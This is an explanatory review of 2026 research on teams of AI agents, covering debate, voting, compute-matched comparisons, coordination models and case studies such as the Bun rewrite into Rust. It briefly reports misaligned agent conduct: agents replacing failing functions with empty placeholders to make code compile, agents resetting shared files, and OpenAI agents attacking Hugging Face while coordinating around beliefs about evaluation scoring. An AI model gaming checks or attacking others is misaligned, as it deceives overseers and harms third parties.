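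Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested the effect of diversity in teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and varied the models, the personas in the prompts (such as "careful logician"), or both. Two agents with different models and personas were right 67.7% of the time when they voted, slightly more often than sixteen identical agents, which were right 65.3% of the time.

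They also proposed a measure of diversity, K*, that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It works in four steps:

1. A separate model turns each agent's written reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A program measures how similar each pair of embeddings is and puts the results in a table.
3. It scales the table so that its eigenvalues, which show how much of the variation lies in each independent direction, add up to 1.
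4. It computes K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λ log₂ λ and each λ is one of the eigenvalues.

K* is 1 if all the agents write the same thing and equals the number of agents if their texts have nothing in common. For two agents whose texts have a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and K* is about 1.2.

On ARC, a set of school science questions, K* rose from 1.20 for identical agents to 1.52 for the most diverse teams, while voting accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%. But giving agents different personas alone raised K* by 0.15 and accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Using different models raised K* by just 0.04 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas seem to have changed mainly how the agents wrote, so a designer who maximised K* could end up with agents that write differently but make the same mistakes.

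The claim that two diverse agents match sixteen identical ones also doesn't show that diverse teams pass the best-member test. Yang and colleagues averaged the results for identical agents over the three models, so the diverse pair beat a typical model's team but may not have beaten the best model's. Diversity can also hurt performance when it adds weaker members. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found that a mixture-of-agents team of three large models and two small ones scored 67.5% on a test where a team of three large ones alone scored 70.1%.

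### Debate against one agent with the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) matched compute by giving single agents and groups the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Each group had to divide this budget among its agents. The paper tested four models on questions that require combining several facts, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace.

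Their theoretical argument is that passing messages can lose information but can't add any. If an agent reads a set of documents and writes a summary, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the documents do. An ideal reasoner with all the documents would therefore do at least as well as one with only the summaries. Real models are not ideal reasoners, especially when the text is long or full of distractions, so a group that filters the text well could still do better than a single model that reads all of it.

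With only 100 thinking tokens, a debate was right 37.0% of the time on average and a single agent 29.0%. Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither produced useful reasoning with so few tokens. With 500, the single agent was slightly ahead, at 39.0% to 38.0%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a re-analysis of multi-agent studies, calculated how far groups were ahead or behind at each budget:

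| Thinking tokens | Group's average lead over a single agent |
|---|---|
| 100 | +7.7 points |
| 500 | −1.2 points |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | −2.3 to −3.5 points |

In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, scored 66.0% in a debate on one benchmark and 60.0% alone, with a nominal budget of 500 tokens in both cases. Tran and Kiela warn that Google's budget setting didn't control computation reliably. A single Gemini call tended to produce much less visible reasoning than the budget allowed, so a group that made several calls could end up reasoning more than one model working alone.

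PACE stands for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. It covers 516 group configurations from nine studies, including Tran and Kiela's, and sorts the results by what the group had to beat:

| Opponent | Comparisons | Group's average lead |
|---|---|---|
| One agent giving one answer | 358 | −3.2 points |
| A vote over several independent answers | 360 | −5.1 points |
| One agent with the same limit on thinking tokens or steps | 114 | −1.2 points |

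One study supplies half of the comparisons in the first row. Without it, groups were only 0.5 points behind a single answer. When thinking or steps were equal, the average difference was also slightly below zero. In studies that reported both a single answer and a vote, groups beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the vote.

In one of the nine studies, Choi and colleagues show that the measured benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. Five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer. But a vote over the answers those five agents gave before they debated was right 74.7% of the time, about three points higher than the debate, without the extra computation.

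Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses two rates to explain how this can happen: the share of wrong agents that switch to the right answer in each round, and the share of right agents that switch to a wrong one. If the first is 20% and the second is 10%, a group whose members are right half of the time gains 5 percentage points in a round because it has many errors to fix, while a group whose members are right 80% of the time loses 4. The break-even accuracy is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. Under this model, debate helps weak agents and harms strong ones unless something other than the agents' opinions separates good changes from bad.

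PACE also includes a new experiment, in which five copies of a model with 8 billion weights debated 250 exam questions over three rounds. The debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers and was right 56.7% of the time. A vote over 16 answers used fewer tokens and was right 58.1% of the time. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, but the debaters became much more confident in their mistakes, ending up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. An engineer who took unanimity as a sign of safety would be misled far more often after a debate.

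All the debaters had the same information, so they had little to tell each other. In another test, five agents all saw clues that pointed to a wrong answer, and each also had a few private clues that, combined with the others', pointed to the right one. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, which was better than a vote among the five (7.7%) but worse than random guessing (25%). A single agent that saw all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. Together, the five agents mentioned every private clue in only 6% of cases. A larger model might share information better, but connecting agents doesn't ensure that they pool what they know.

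The audit found four kinds of case where groups did better than the stronger opponents:

- Wunderlich and colleagues found small gains for debate and mixture-of-agents when they compared methods at roughly equal computing time.
- Groups won in Tran and Kiela's experiment when each system had only 100 thinking tokens.
- In one study, experts designed a workflow with specialised tools and outside checks. It was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for a vote over five answers and 20.2% to 63.0% for automatically designed groups.
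- Groups gained on financial research that they could split into separate searches, but lost on software and planning tasks whose steps depended on one another.

The expert workflow had by far the largest gain, but the vote didn't have the same tools and checks, so the result can't show how much of that gain came from communication between the agents.

Six of the nine studies were designed to question the benefits of multi-agent systems, so PACE can't show how often groups help in general. Only two studies matched the amount of thinking or the number of steps, and the new experiments relied mainly on one small model. The evidence counts against the claim that agents reliably answer questions better when connected, but it doesn't show whether some arrangement of stronger models would.

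### Why another study favoured groups

Wunderlich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from most of this research. They tested 34 configurations of four methods on 1,000 exam questions, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. With up to about 20 times as much computation, the best results were 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents. Voting stopped improving at around 10 answers, while mixture-of-agents was still improving with the largest teams they tried.

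Part of the disagreement comes from how they measured computation. They estimated running time, and their formulas imply that on their hardware a model takes about 12 times as long to write a token as to read one. Agents in a group read a lot of what the others wrote, so groups appear to use much less computation by this measure than in the PACE experiment, which counted tokens read and written equally. Tran and Kiela counted only thinking tokens. Running time is a sensible measure for someone who pays for hardware, so neither side is simply wrong.

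The leads over voting, 1.3 and 2.7 points, are also smaller than each score's margin of error of about 3 points. Similar patterns on another benchmark and with a smaller model make pure chance less likely. But comparing the best of many configurations favours methods with more settings to try, since one setting may do well by luck. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, none of 20 group designs was better than the baseline, yet choosing the best one without accounting for the search produced a false win 24.6% of the time.

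The studies also used different models. Wunderlich and colleagues tested only models that don't reason at length before answering, and these may gain more from a second look than the models in Tran and Kiela's study. Even in Wunderlich and colleagues' results, using a better model helped more than using a group. A single model with 70 billion weights scored 64.3%, while no team of models with 8 billion weights each reached 53%, although the largest teams used more computation than the single model.

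### Selecting the best answer with a checker

A vote needs the right answer to be common, but selection needs it to appear only once. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p = 5% of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is about 92%. A vote would almost certainly fail here if the wrong attempts often shared the same mistake. A reliable checker finds a correct answer if there is one, and more attempts make that more likely, so selection can keep improving after voting has stalled. But copies of a model can share blind spots, and if every copy always fails a problem, p = 0 and more attempts don't help.

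Selection also works on problems without a single right answer, where the aim is to get the best score. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if one team makes n independent attempts and another makes m, the first team wins with probability n/(n + m), or odds of n to m, because each attempt is equally likely to be the best. Ten times as many attempts gives odds of 10 to 1, which is a gain of 400 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. Every further tenfold increase adds another 400.

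The rule describes how often the larger team wins, not by how much, and the margin can be tiny. In one well-known problem, the goal is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. An AI system set a record by raising that sum from 2.634 to 2.635. Similarly, a larger team designing a spacecraft might win every comparison but save only a few grams.

The researchers compared this rule with four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 14 open-ended programming and research problems with automatic scoring. Each agent could spend up to 100 million tokens in one long session. At first the agents often improved faster than repeated independent attempts, because they built on their earlier work, but later they improved more slowly. On one packing problem, dividing the tokens among three sessions and keeping the best result beat a single long session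 by 264 Elo points. Using three sessions also beat using ten shorter ones by 355 points, so each attempt still needed enough time to develop.

This benefit comes from using several agents, but they didn't need to communicate to get it, and it didn't make them superhuman. In a programming contest with the same scoring, the agents' progress flattened within a few days, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them.

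Selection depends on how accurate the checker is. Suppose agents produce 1,000 designs, of which 10 are sound, and a checker accepts all the sound designs but also 5% of the unsound ones. It will accept about 60 designs, roughly 50 of them unsound. Producing 10,000 designs in the same proportions gives the engineers more to choose from, but about five in six of the accepted designs are still unsound.

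Choosing the highest-scoring design can make scoring errors more harmful. If a simulator underestimates heating at sharp edges, designs with sharp edges will score too well. Perhaps none of ten candidates benefits from this error, but the winner among ten thousand probably does, so further search can raise the top score while making the chosen spacecraft worse.

An AI model is a particularly risky checker if it shares the blind spots of the models that wrote the candidate answers. In one setup in Tran and Kiela's experiment, several agents answered separately and a model judge chose between their answers. With a total of 500 thinking tokens, this setup was right about 31% of the time on average, compared with 39% for a single agent. The agents had to divide the tokens between them, so their answers were probably worse to begin with, and the experiment can't show how much the judge's mistakes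 lowered the score.

An imperfect checker can still be useful. In the debate example where agents that were right 80% of the time lost 4 points per round, a checker that let through every correction and blocked more than half of the harmful changes would have turned the loss into a gain. After a search over thousands of designs, engineers also need to test the winner with a method the search didn't use, preferably one with different errors. For instance, a physical heating test could reveal that the simulator had scored a sharp edge too highly.

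## Dividing one job among many agents

In voting, debate and selection, several agents work on the same problem. A network that designed a spacecraft would also have to divide the work and make the parts fit together.

Dividing a job among agents saves time because they can work on different parts at once, and it lets each agent use its limited context for its own part. But the agents must exchange information and fit their work together, which takes time and computation and introduces errors. A team does better than one agent only when the benefits of dividing the work outweigh these drawbacks.

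### One job from start to finish

Suppose engineers ask a team of agents to take 40 kg out of a small lunar lander without making it less reliable. In a common arrangement, a lead agent runs the job in five steps:

1. The lead agent splits the job and writes a brief for each worker agent.
2. The workers do their parts, each with its own tools and context.
3. The workers hand back their results, often as summaries.
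4. The lead agent resolves conflicts between the results.
5. The lead agent, or a separate checker, tests the whole design against the original request.

Problems can start with the lead agent's briefs. It might ask one worker for lighter landing legs and another for a smaller engine, without telling either that a smaller engine means a harder landing. Both workers could follow their briefs exactly and still produce a lander whose legs break on landing.

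As the agents work, their information about the job can diverge. The propulsion worker may change the shape of the fuel tank while the structures worker keeps designing a frame for the old shape. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which agents' views of their environment overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

More information is lost when the workers report back. A worker that has read 200 pages of test reports might return a half-page summary and leave out that nobody tested a valve below freezing. Kim and colleagues call this loss a "coordination tax". A single agent keeps its whole history in one place, but a team has to compress what it knows into messages.

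The lead agent then has to settle conflicts without having seen most of the evidence. If the thermal worker asks for 5 kg more insulation and the structures worker reports that the frame can't carry it, the lead agent may side with whichever summary sounds more confident.

At the final check, every part may meet its brief even though the lander doesn't work, and by then the cause can be hard to find. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes how one agent's subtle mistake can spread through later steps, distort the information the agents share and derail their planning. Researchers have begun to develop methods for tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it.

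Small losses in the handovers between agents add up. Dividing a job into 20 parts creates 40 handovers, a brief and a report for each part. If each handover has a 1% chance of losing essential information without anyone noticing, all 40 go well only 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. A single agent could also make a mistake in any of the 20 parts, but it would have no handovers.

### How much faster a team can finish

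Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the greatest speed-up a team could achieve if coordination cost nothing. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, discuss how it might carry over to AI agents. The law is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/p)

Here S is the speed-up, f is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, and p is the number of agents.

Say the lander job would take one agent 100 hours, of which 80 can be split among a team. The other 20 hours are spent planning the split, settling conflicts and checking the result. Four agents need 20 + 80/4 = 40 hours, so they finish 2.5 times as fast. A million agents would still need just over 20 hours, so no team can be more than five times as fast as one agent. If only half the work could be split, the limit would be twice as fast.

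Real teams do worse than this because each new member adds some coordination. The last column of this table assumes, purely for illustration, that every agent after the first adds half an hour to the work that the team can't split:

| Agents | Hours with free coordination | Hours with half an hour per extra agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 41.5 |
| 13 | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 70.3 |
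| 200 | 20.4 | 119.9 |

Under that assumption, the fastest team has 13 agents, and 200 agents take longer than one. Lin and colleagues propose their own formula for the speed-up from agents but describe it as a back-of-envelope guide that still needs testing.

Amdahl's law is only about time. If a team takes 26 hours to produce the same lander that one agent would have produced in 100, it has not designed anything beyond that agent's ability. The team may still be worth having, for example if engineers use the time saved to try three more designs.

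### Competence and coordination in *Organizing Intelligence*

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a model of how much a team produces, as well as how fast. It covers firms made up of people, AI agents or both. The model separates competence, which is how good the members are at the tasks themselves, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In the paper's main example,

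output per member = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y\*) × 1/(1+m)

where m is the number of members, L is the team's competence, y\* is its average coordination, and φ sets how much the team gains from dividing work. The factor with φ rises quickly in small teams and then levels off, because a job can only be divided so finely. The factor with y\* represents members building on each other's work. The last factor represents attention, which each member has to spread over more colleagues as the team grows.

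The last two factors combine into (1+m)^(y\*−1). If y\* is below 1, this shrinks as the team grows, and beyond some size it outweighs the gains from dividing work. Output per member peaks at

m\* = φ/(1 − y\*) − 1

The example sets φ to 1.75. With y\* = 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6 members. With y\* = 0.97, it is 1.75/0.03 − 1, or about 57. L does not appear in the formula, so more competent members make a team of any size more productive but do not change the best size.

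Imas and colleagues illustrate this with coders whose coordination is 0.75. Each produces 3.6 units alone, 5.0 in a team of six and 4.8 in a team of twelve. Twelve coders therefore produce more as two teams of six than as one team.

If y\* is exactly 1, the last two factors cancel, and output per member keeps rising towards a ceiling as the team grows. If y\* is above 1, (1+m)^(y\*−1) grows without limit. With y\* = 1.25, it reaches 2 in a team of 15 and 4 in a team of 255. Larger teams then always produce more per member, so there is no best size. Imas and colleagues call such agents "supercooperative".

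This is probably the clearest statement of what would have to be true for ever larger networks to keep producing gains. But the unlimited growth comes from the formula that Imas and colleagues chose, which they call a little ad hoc. An actual job may run out of useful work for more agents to do. They say their scenarios are not forecasts, and that whether and when AI crosses the threshold is "an empirical question".

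In the model, a team's competence also depends on who is on it. A coder who rates 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, because the formula for L penalises weak spots. A writer with the opposite skills also scores 1.8. Together they average 5 at both tasks, so the team's competence is 5. Copies of one AI model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so they can't make up for each other's weak spots, and a team of them has the same competence as a single copy. The team could still gain from dividing the work.

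### Which jobs gain from a team

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the prompts, tools and total computation the same and varied how the agents worked together:

| Architecture | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does the whole job |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system combines their outputs |
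| Centralized | A lead agent coordinates the others and checks their work |
| Decentralized | Agents exchange messages directly |
| Hybrid | A lead agent coordinates, but the others also message each other |

The six benchmarks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office tasks, software repair and work in a computer terminal. Some of the largest differences were these:

| Task | Team | Score relative to a single agent |
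|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralized | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralized | +9.2% |
| Game planning | All four kinds of team | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes. An 80.8% gain would raise a score of 30% to about 54%, and a 70% loss would lower the same starting score to 9%.

Financial analysis splits well because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its debts. In the planning game, each step limits the options for the next, so no agent can plan far ahead without knowing what the others have done. The teams also had to share a fixed amount of computation, so the more they used for messages, the less they had for planning.

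Kim and colleagues estimate that when agents worked independently, errors were amplified 17.2-fold because individual mistakes carried through to the final output. Having a lead agent check the work before combining it reduced this to 4.4-fold. On financial analysis, the checked teams gained more from dividing the work than they lost to the added errors.

Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Single agents will pass that threshold on more tasks as models improve. Tasks that required many tools were difficult for teams too, because each agent had only part of the computation available for using them. This is a problem for spacecraft design, which depends on many different simulators and databases.

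The 45% mark is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it did pick the best architecture for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had set aside to test it. None of the benchmarks involved designing hardware. A lander project would probably contain both kinds of work. Agents could look up the properties of 50 alloys in parallel, but they couldn't settle the engine, tank and frame separately.

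### What goes wrong in practice

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and found that teams often did barely better than single agents. Their list of what went wrong has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. According to the conference version of the paper, they built the list from 150 records of agents at work and then used it to label more than 1,600. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, gives one breakdown:

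| Category | Share of failures | Example on the lander job |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | about 42% | Nobody tells the thermal worker when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | about 37% | Two workers assume different fuel masses |
| Verification and termination | about 21% | The checker approves a design without running the landing simulation |

Imas and colleagues cite this research for the claim that teams of agents fail on 41% to 87% of tasks because of misalignment, lost context and poor verification. But the largest category of failure in the research is poor specification, which doesn't quite fit that explanation, because a vague instruction can ruin a single agent's work too. To show how much harm the teamwork did, the failure rates also have to be compared with those of single agents on the same tasks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based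 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites one such comparison, in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that better specification, through changes to the prompts or the rules for communication, was not enough. Cemri and colleagues concluded that the systems needed deeper changes, such as agents that are better at working out what their teammates know and need.

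Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed runs by teams of agents on medical questions, programming, finance and other tasks. Failures to correct errors and to reach a sound joint decision mattered more than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many problems appeared just after agents first saw each other's answers. Some teams agreed too early, and others dropped a correct answer that only a minority supported. Pitre and colleagues recommend that teams preserve minority views and check the evidence before they finish. Because they studied only failed runs, their results can't show how often discussion saved a run that would otherwise have failed.

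### Adding agents or letting one think longer

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one to eight copies of the same model. The copies discussed one question for three rounds, each reading everything written so far, and then the first copy gave the final answer. Because the copies did not divide the job, the experiment tests the benefits and drawbacks of communication alone.

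Adding agents consistently failed to help teams of small models, with 7 or 8 billion weights. With models about ten times larger, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the team grew. On abstract algebra, teams made up of copies of one model were right 60.8% of the time with two copies, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. In this test, Li and colleagues padded the discussions with neutral text so that every team read the same amount, so longer text alone can't explain the fall. They attribute it to coordination problems such as repetition and conflicting lines of reasoning.

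The evidence for the curve is thin. Each subject had only 17 questions, which each team answered three times, so the drop from 72.5% to 64.7% is four answers out of 51. Li and colleagues also claim the inverted U only for systems in which at least two team sizes did no worse than a single copy. That rule excludes systems where adding agents never helped, which makes an early rise more likely among the rest.

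Doubling the number of copies roughly quadruples the total reading if each copy reads every earlier message before writing a new one. Over three rounds, four copies write 12 messages and read 66 in total, while eight copies write 24 and read 276. A lead agent avoids most of this reading because the workers don't have to read each other's messages, but it then has to decide what each worker needs to know.

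A developer can use the same computation either to add agents or to let one agent reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two in 2026, and Imas and colleagues report that he found adding agents gave roughly half the gain of longer reasoning. Output grew in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so 100 agents would produce about 9 to 23 times as much as one.

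In large teams, that power plays the same role as y\* in *Organizing Intelligence*. Putting it into the formula for the best team size, with φ = 1.75, gives two to five agents. This is only a rough estimate because Imas and colleagues chose that value for their example and did not measure it. They also warn that Ord's figures leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is one of the main reasons to use many agents.

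Ord guesses that larger teams may become competitive on very long jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can consider about a million tokens at once. Beyond that, it has to replace its earlier reasoning with a summary, so a single agent loses information much as a team does. But ten agents that each reason for 900,000 tokens can't read all of each other's work either, so they also have to exchange summaries. Ord thinks there may be "something real here", but finds it hard to specify. Spacecraft design would surely take far more than a million tokens, which is where he expects the existing measurements to be least reliable.

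The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that parallel agents are good for solving problems faster but much less useful for solving harder ones. He finds that the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop. He acknowledges that there are fewer experiments than he would like and that better ways of dividing problems could change his conclusion. His projections run to a billion agents, so a small error in the measured trend could greatly change the result.

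### Whether agents can learn to work together

People who expect more from networks can reply that these experiments show the limits of current teams, and that AI agents don't share the main causes of human coordination problems. Imas and colleagues list three such causes: people have limited attention and memory, they lose much of what they know when they try to explain it, and they have their own careers to look after. Copies of an AI model have identical weights and can pass on their complete working state, including notes, code and reasoning. They can also all pursue the same objective.

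A lead agent that has studied the lander for hours can copy its entire context to ten workers, so that they all start with the same information. No human manager can do that. Combining the workers' results is harder. If each worker produces 900,000 tokens of its own reasoning, the lead agent would have to read about nine million tokens to take it all in, which is far more than a model with a one-million-token limit can hold.

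A complete record also includes the mistakes. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, compared two ways for agents to pass on their reasoning. An agent either finished its whole answer first or sent each step to the next agent as soon as it had written it. When four copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a chain, the average scores on eight tests of maths, science and programming were:

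| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 66.3% |
| Four agents passing on finished answers | 73.5% |
| Four agents passing on each step as they wrote it | 81.7% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the steps. Early steps tend to be more reliable than late ones, and an agent that receives the early steps first can form its own view before it sees the errors. Sending steps one at a time did 24 points better than sending finished answers when the researchers corrupted only the last steps, and 36 points worse when they corrupted only the first.

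In their model, a correct step raises the next agent's chance of being right by δ, and a wrong step lowers it by ε. Passing on a step helps on average if its chance of being correct is above ε/(δ + ε). If a wrong step does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, sharing every step helps on average only when more than two-thirds of the steps are correct.

The experiment shows that better communication can improve a team considerably, though some of its lead over a single agent may come from the extra computation. Adding agents helped less. With GPT-5.4, going from 2 agents to 64 raised the score on a maths competition from 58.3% to 68.2%, removing about a quarter of the errors.

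Agents that share an objective don't compete over careers, but they won't necessarily do what their users want. Imas and colleagues point out that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated around false beliefs about how an evaluation would score them.

The most promising reply is that developers can train agents to cooperate. Li and colleagues used models from 2024, and Cemri and colleagues studied systems from early 2025. In June 2025 Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's public discussion of this work, still compared AI models to cavemen because they worked in isolation. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. The agents work out their own structure for each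 task instead of following a hierarchy that engineers designed.

Brown called this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Imas and colleagues write that agents in training easily settle into working independently. One likely reason is that training gives an agent little reward for sending useful messages until the others have learned to act on them. Brown also attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for longer. He works on multi-agent systems himself, so he has little reason to understate their contribution.

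Some of this training has reached products. OpenAI offers an "ultra" setting for GPT-5.6, which coordinates several agents on parallel parts of a task. OpenAI presents it as its most capable setting, but describes the benefit of the agents as finishing complex tasks faster. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, the management researcher Ethan Mollick says he had expected people to have to design agent teams as carefully as companies. He now thinks that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do". His view carries some weight because he changed his mind, but it rests largely on his own use of these products.

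Peter Bhabra, in *The swarm that designs itself*, also favours letting a lead agent decide how to divide a job among workers, but he recommends a single agent with a large context for deep problems whose steps depend on one another. That matches what Kim and colleagues found on the planning game. Much of the lander job is this kind of problem, because the engine, the tank and the frame all depend on each other.

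Developers could test whether training changes this. Imas and colleagues propose benchmarks that measure how output grows with the number of identical copies when each copy gets a fixed amount of computation. Repeating the measurement for each new generation of models would show whether training brings y\* closer to 1. A team could do well on financial research and still be unable to agree on the design of a fuel tank, so the test for the lander should use design tasks whose parts depend on one another.

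## What large groups of AI agents have achieved

Most experiments on teams of agents use at most a few dozen, on tasks that take minutes or hours. In 2026, companies used much larger groups on real projects. One group translated half a million lines of software in eleven days. Another, with 10,000 agents, reportedly solved a famous problem in mathematics. People who expect networks to exceed human ability can cite these results against critics who call their view speculation.

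In both cases, though, the agents ran on very strong models and used a great deal of computation. The projects are evidence for pooling only if connecting the agents also improved the results.

### Separating the group from the model

Suppose a company announces that 100 connected copies of its new model solved 74 of 100 research problems, where 100 connected copies of its old model solved only 20. To find out what the connection added, someone would have to run the new model in other arrangements, with the same tools and the same checker. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

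| Arrangement | Total computation | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 connected copies of the old model | full | 20 |
| One copy of the new model | one hundredth | 50 |
| One copy of the new model | full | 66 |
| 100 separate copies of the new model, with a checker that picks the best answer | full | 70 |
| 100 connected copies of the new model | full | 74 |

The company's headline gain of 54 problems comes from replacing the old model with the new one. The connected copies also beat a single copy with a small budget by 24 problems, but separate copies that never exchange a message get 20 of those. Connection added only the last four:

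gain from connection = connected score − max(one copy with full computation, separate copies with a checker)

The single copy also needs enough time to do as much work as the group, which is 200 hours if a hundred agents work for two hours each. If both had to stop after two hours, the comparison would mostly measure speed.

Dividing the credit into percentages is harder. If the old model fails at a problem in every arrangement, and the new model solves it only when 100 copies work together, both the better model and the group are necessary. There is no obvious way to decide whether the group deserves 10% of the credit or 50%.

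### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Bun suffered from crashes and memory leaks, many caused by mistakes that the compiler for another language, Rust, would have rejected. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, and estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

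The project went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down in a guide.
2. Agents worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory, other agents challenged their answers, and the results went into a shared table.
3. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
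4. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They fixed failing tests until the whole test suite passed on six platforms.

Sumner ran about 50 of these automated workflows over the eleven days, with up to 64 agents at once. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days, so most of the eleven days went into making the code work.

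For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Agents in a debate read each other's arguments and can persuade each other to make the same mistake. Sumner's reviewers avoided that, although they ran on the same model as the writers and may have tended to miss some of the same faults. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library and then released it while the library was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer pointed out that the program would release the same memory twice.

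About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a copy of the code began to disrupt each other's work. One set aside all unsaved changes, another brought them back, and then an agent reset the files. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands that caused the trouble and split the agents among four copies. Later, when he asked agents to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

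Sumner chose the strategy and spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he had Claude change the workflow that caused it instead of fixing the code by hand. He delegated only part of the work. The agents made a huge number of small decisions, but Sumner, who knew the program well, made the large ones and decided when to accept the result.

Bun was also unusually easy to check. Its tests make about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they work no matter which language Bun is written in. In the two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after the tests passed on all six platforms. Some outside evidence also suggests that it works in practice. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust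 files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on Bun. He concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices.

The project doesn't show that the agents together could do something that one of them couldn't. The old program already specified what each part should do and how the parts fitted together, so agents could translate many files separately. A single agent could have followed the same guide, taken the files one after another and cleared its context before reviewing each one. If all 64 agents had worked without a break, they would have done 704 days of work, so one agent might have needed up to two years. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it isn't known whether a single agent would have finished or got stuck.

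The time saved matters a lot for software. Sumner had ruled out a rewrite by people because it would have meant a year without bug fixes or new features. But engineers designing a new lunar lander have no working lander to translate and no set of a million checks that a correct design must pass.

### Searches and proofs

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) compares a group of agents with a single agent. A lead agent splits a question among several workers, which search the web at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own research tests. But the comparison didn't match compute. Anthropic reported that single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which means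 a team used almost four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage could therefore have come from extra computation.

Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of the newer Claude Opus 5.5, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and further agents helped much less. Beyond ten agents, the main benefit was speed. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. The improvement from one to ten could reflect better teamwork or simply more computation.

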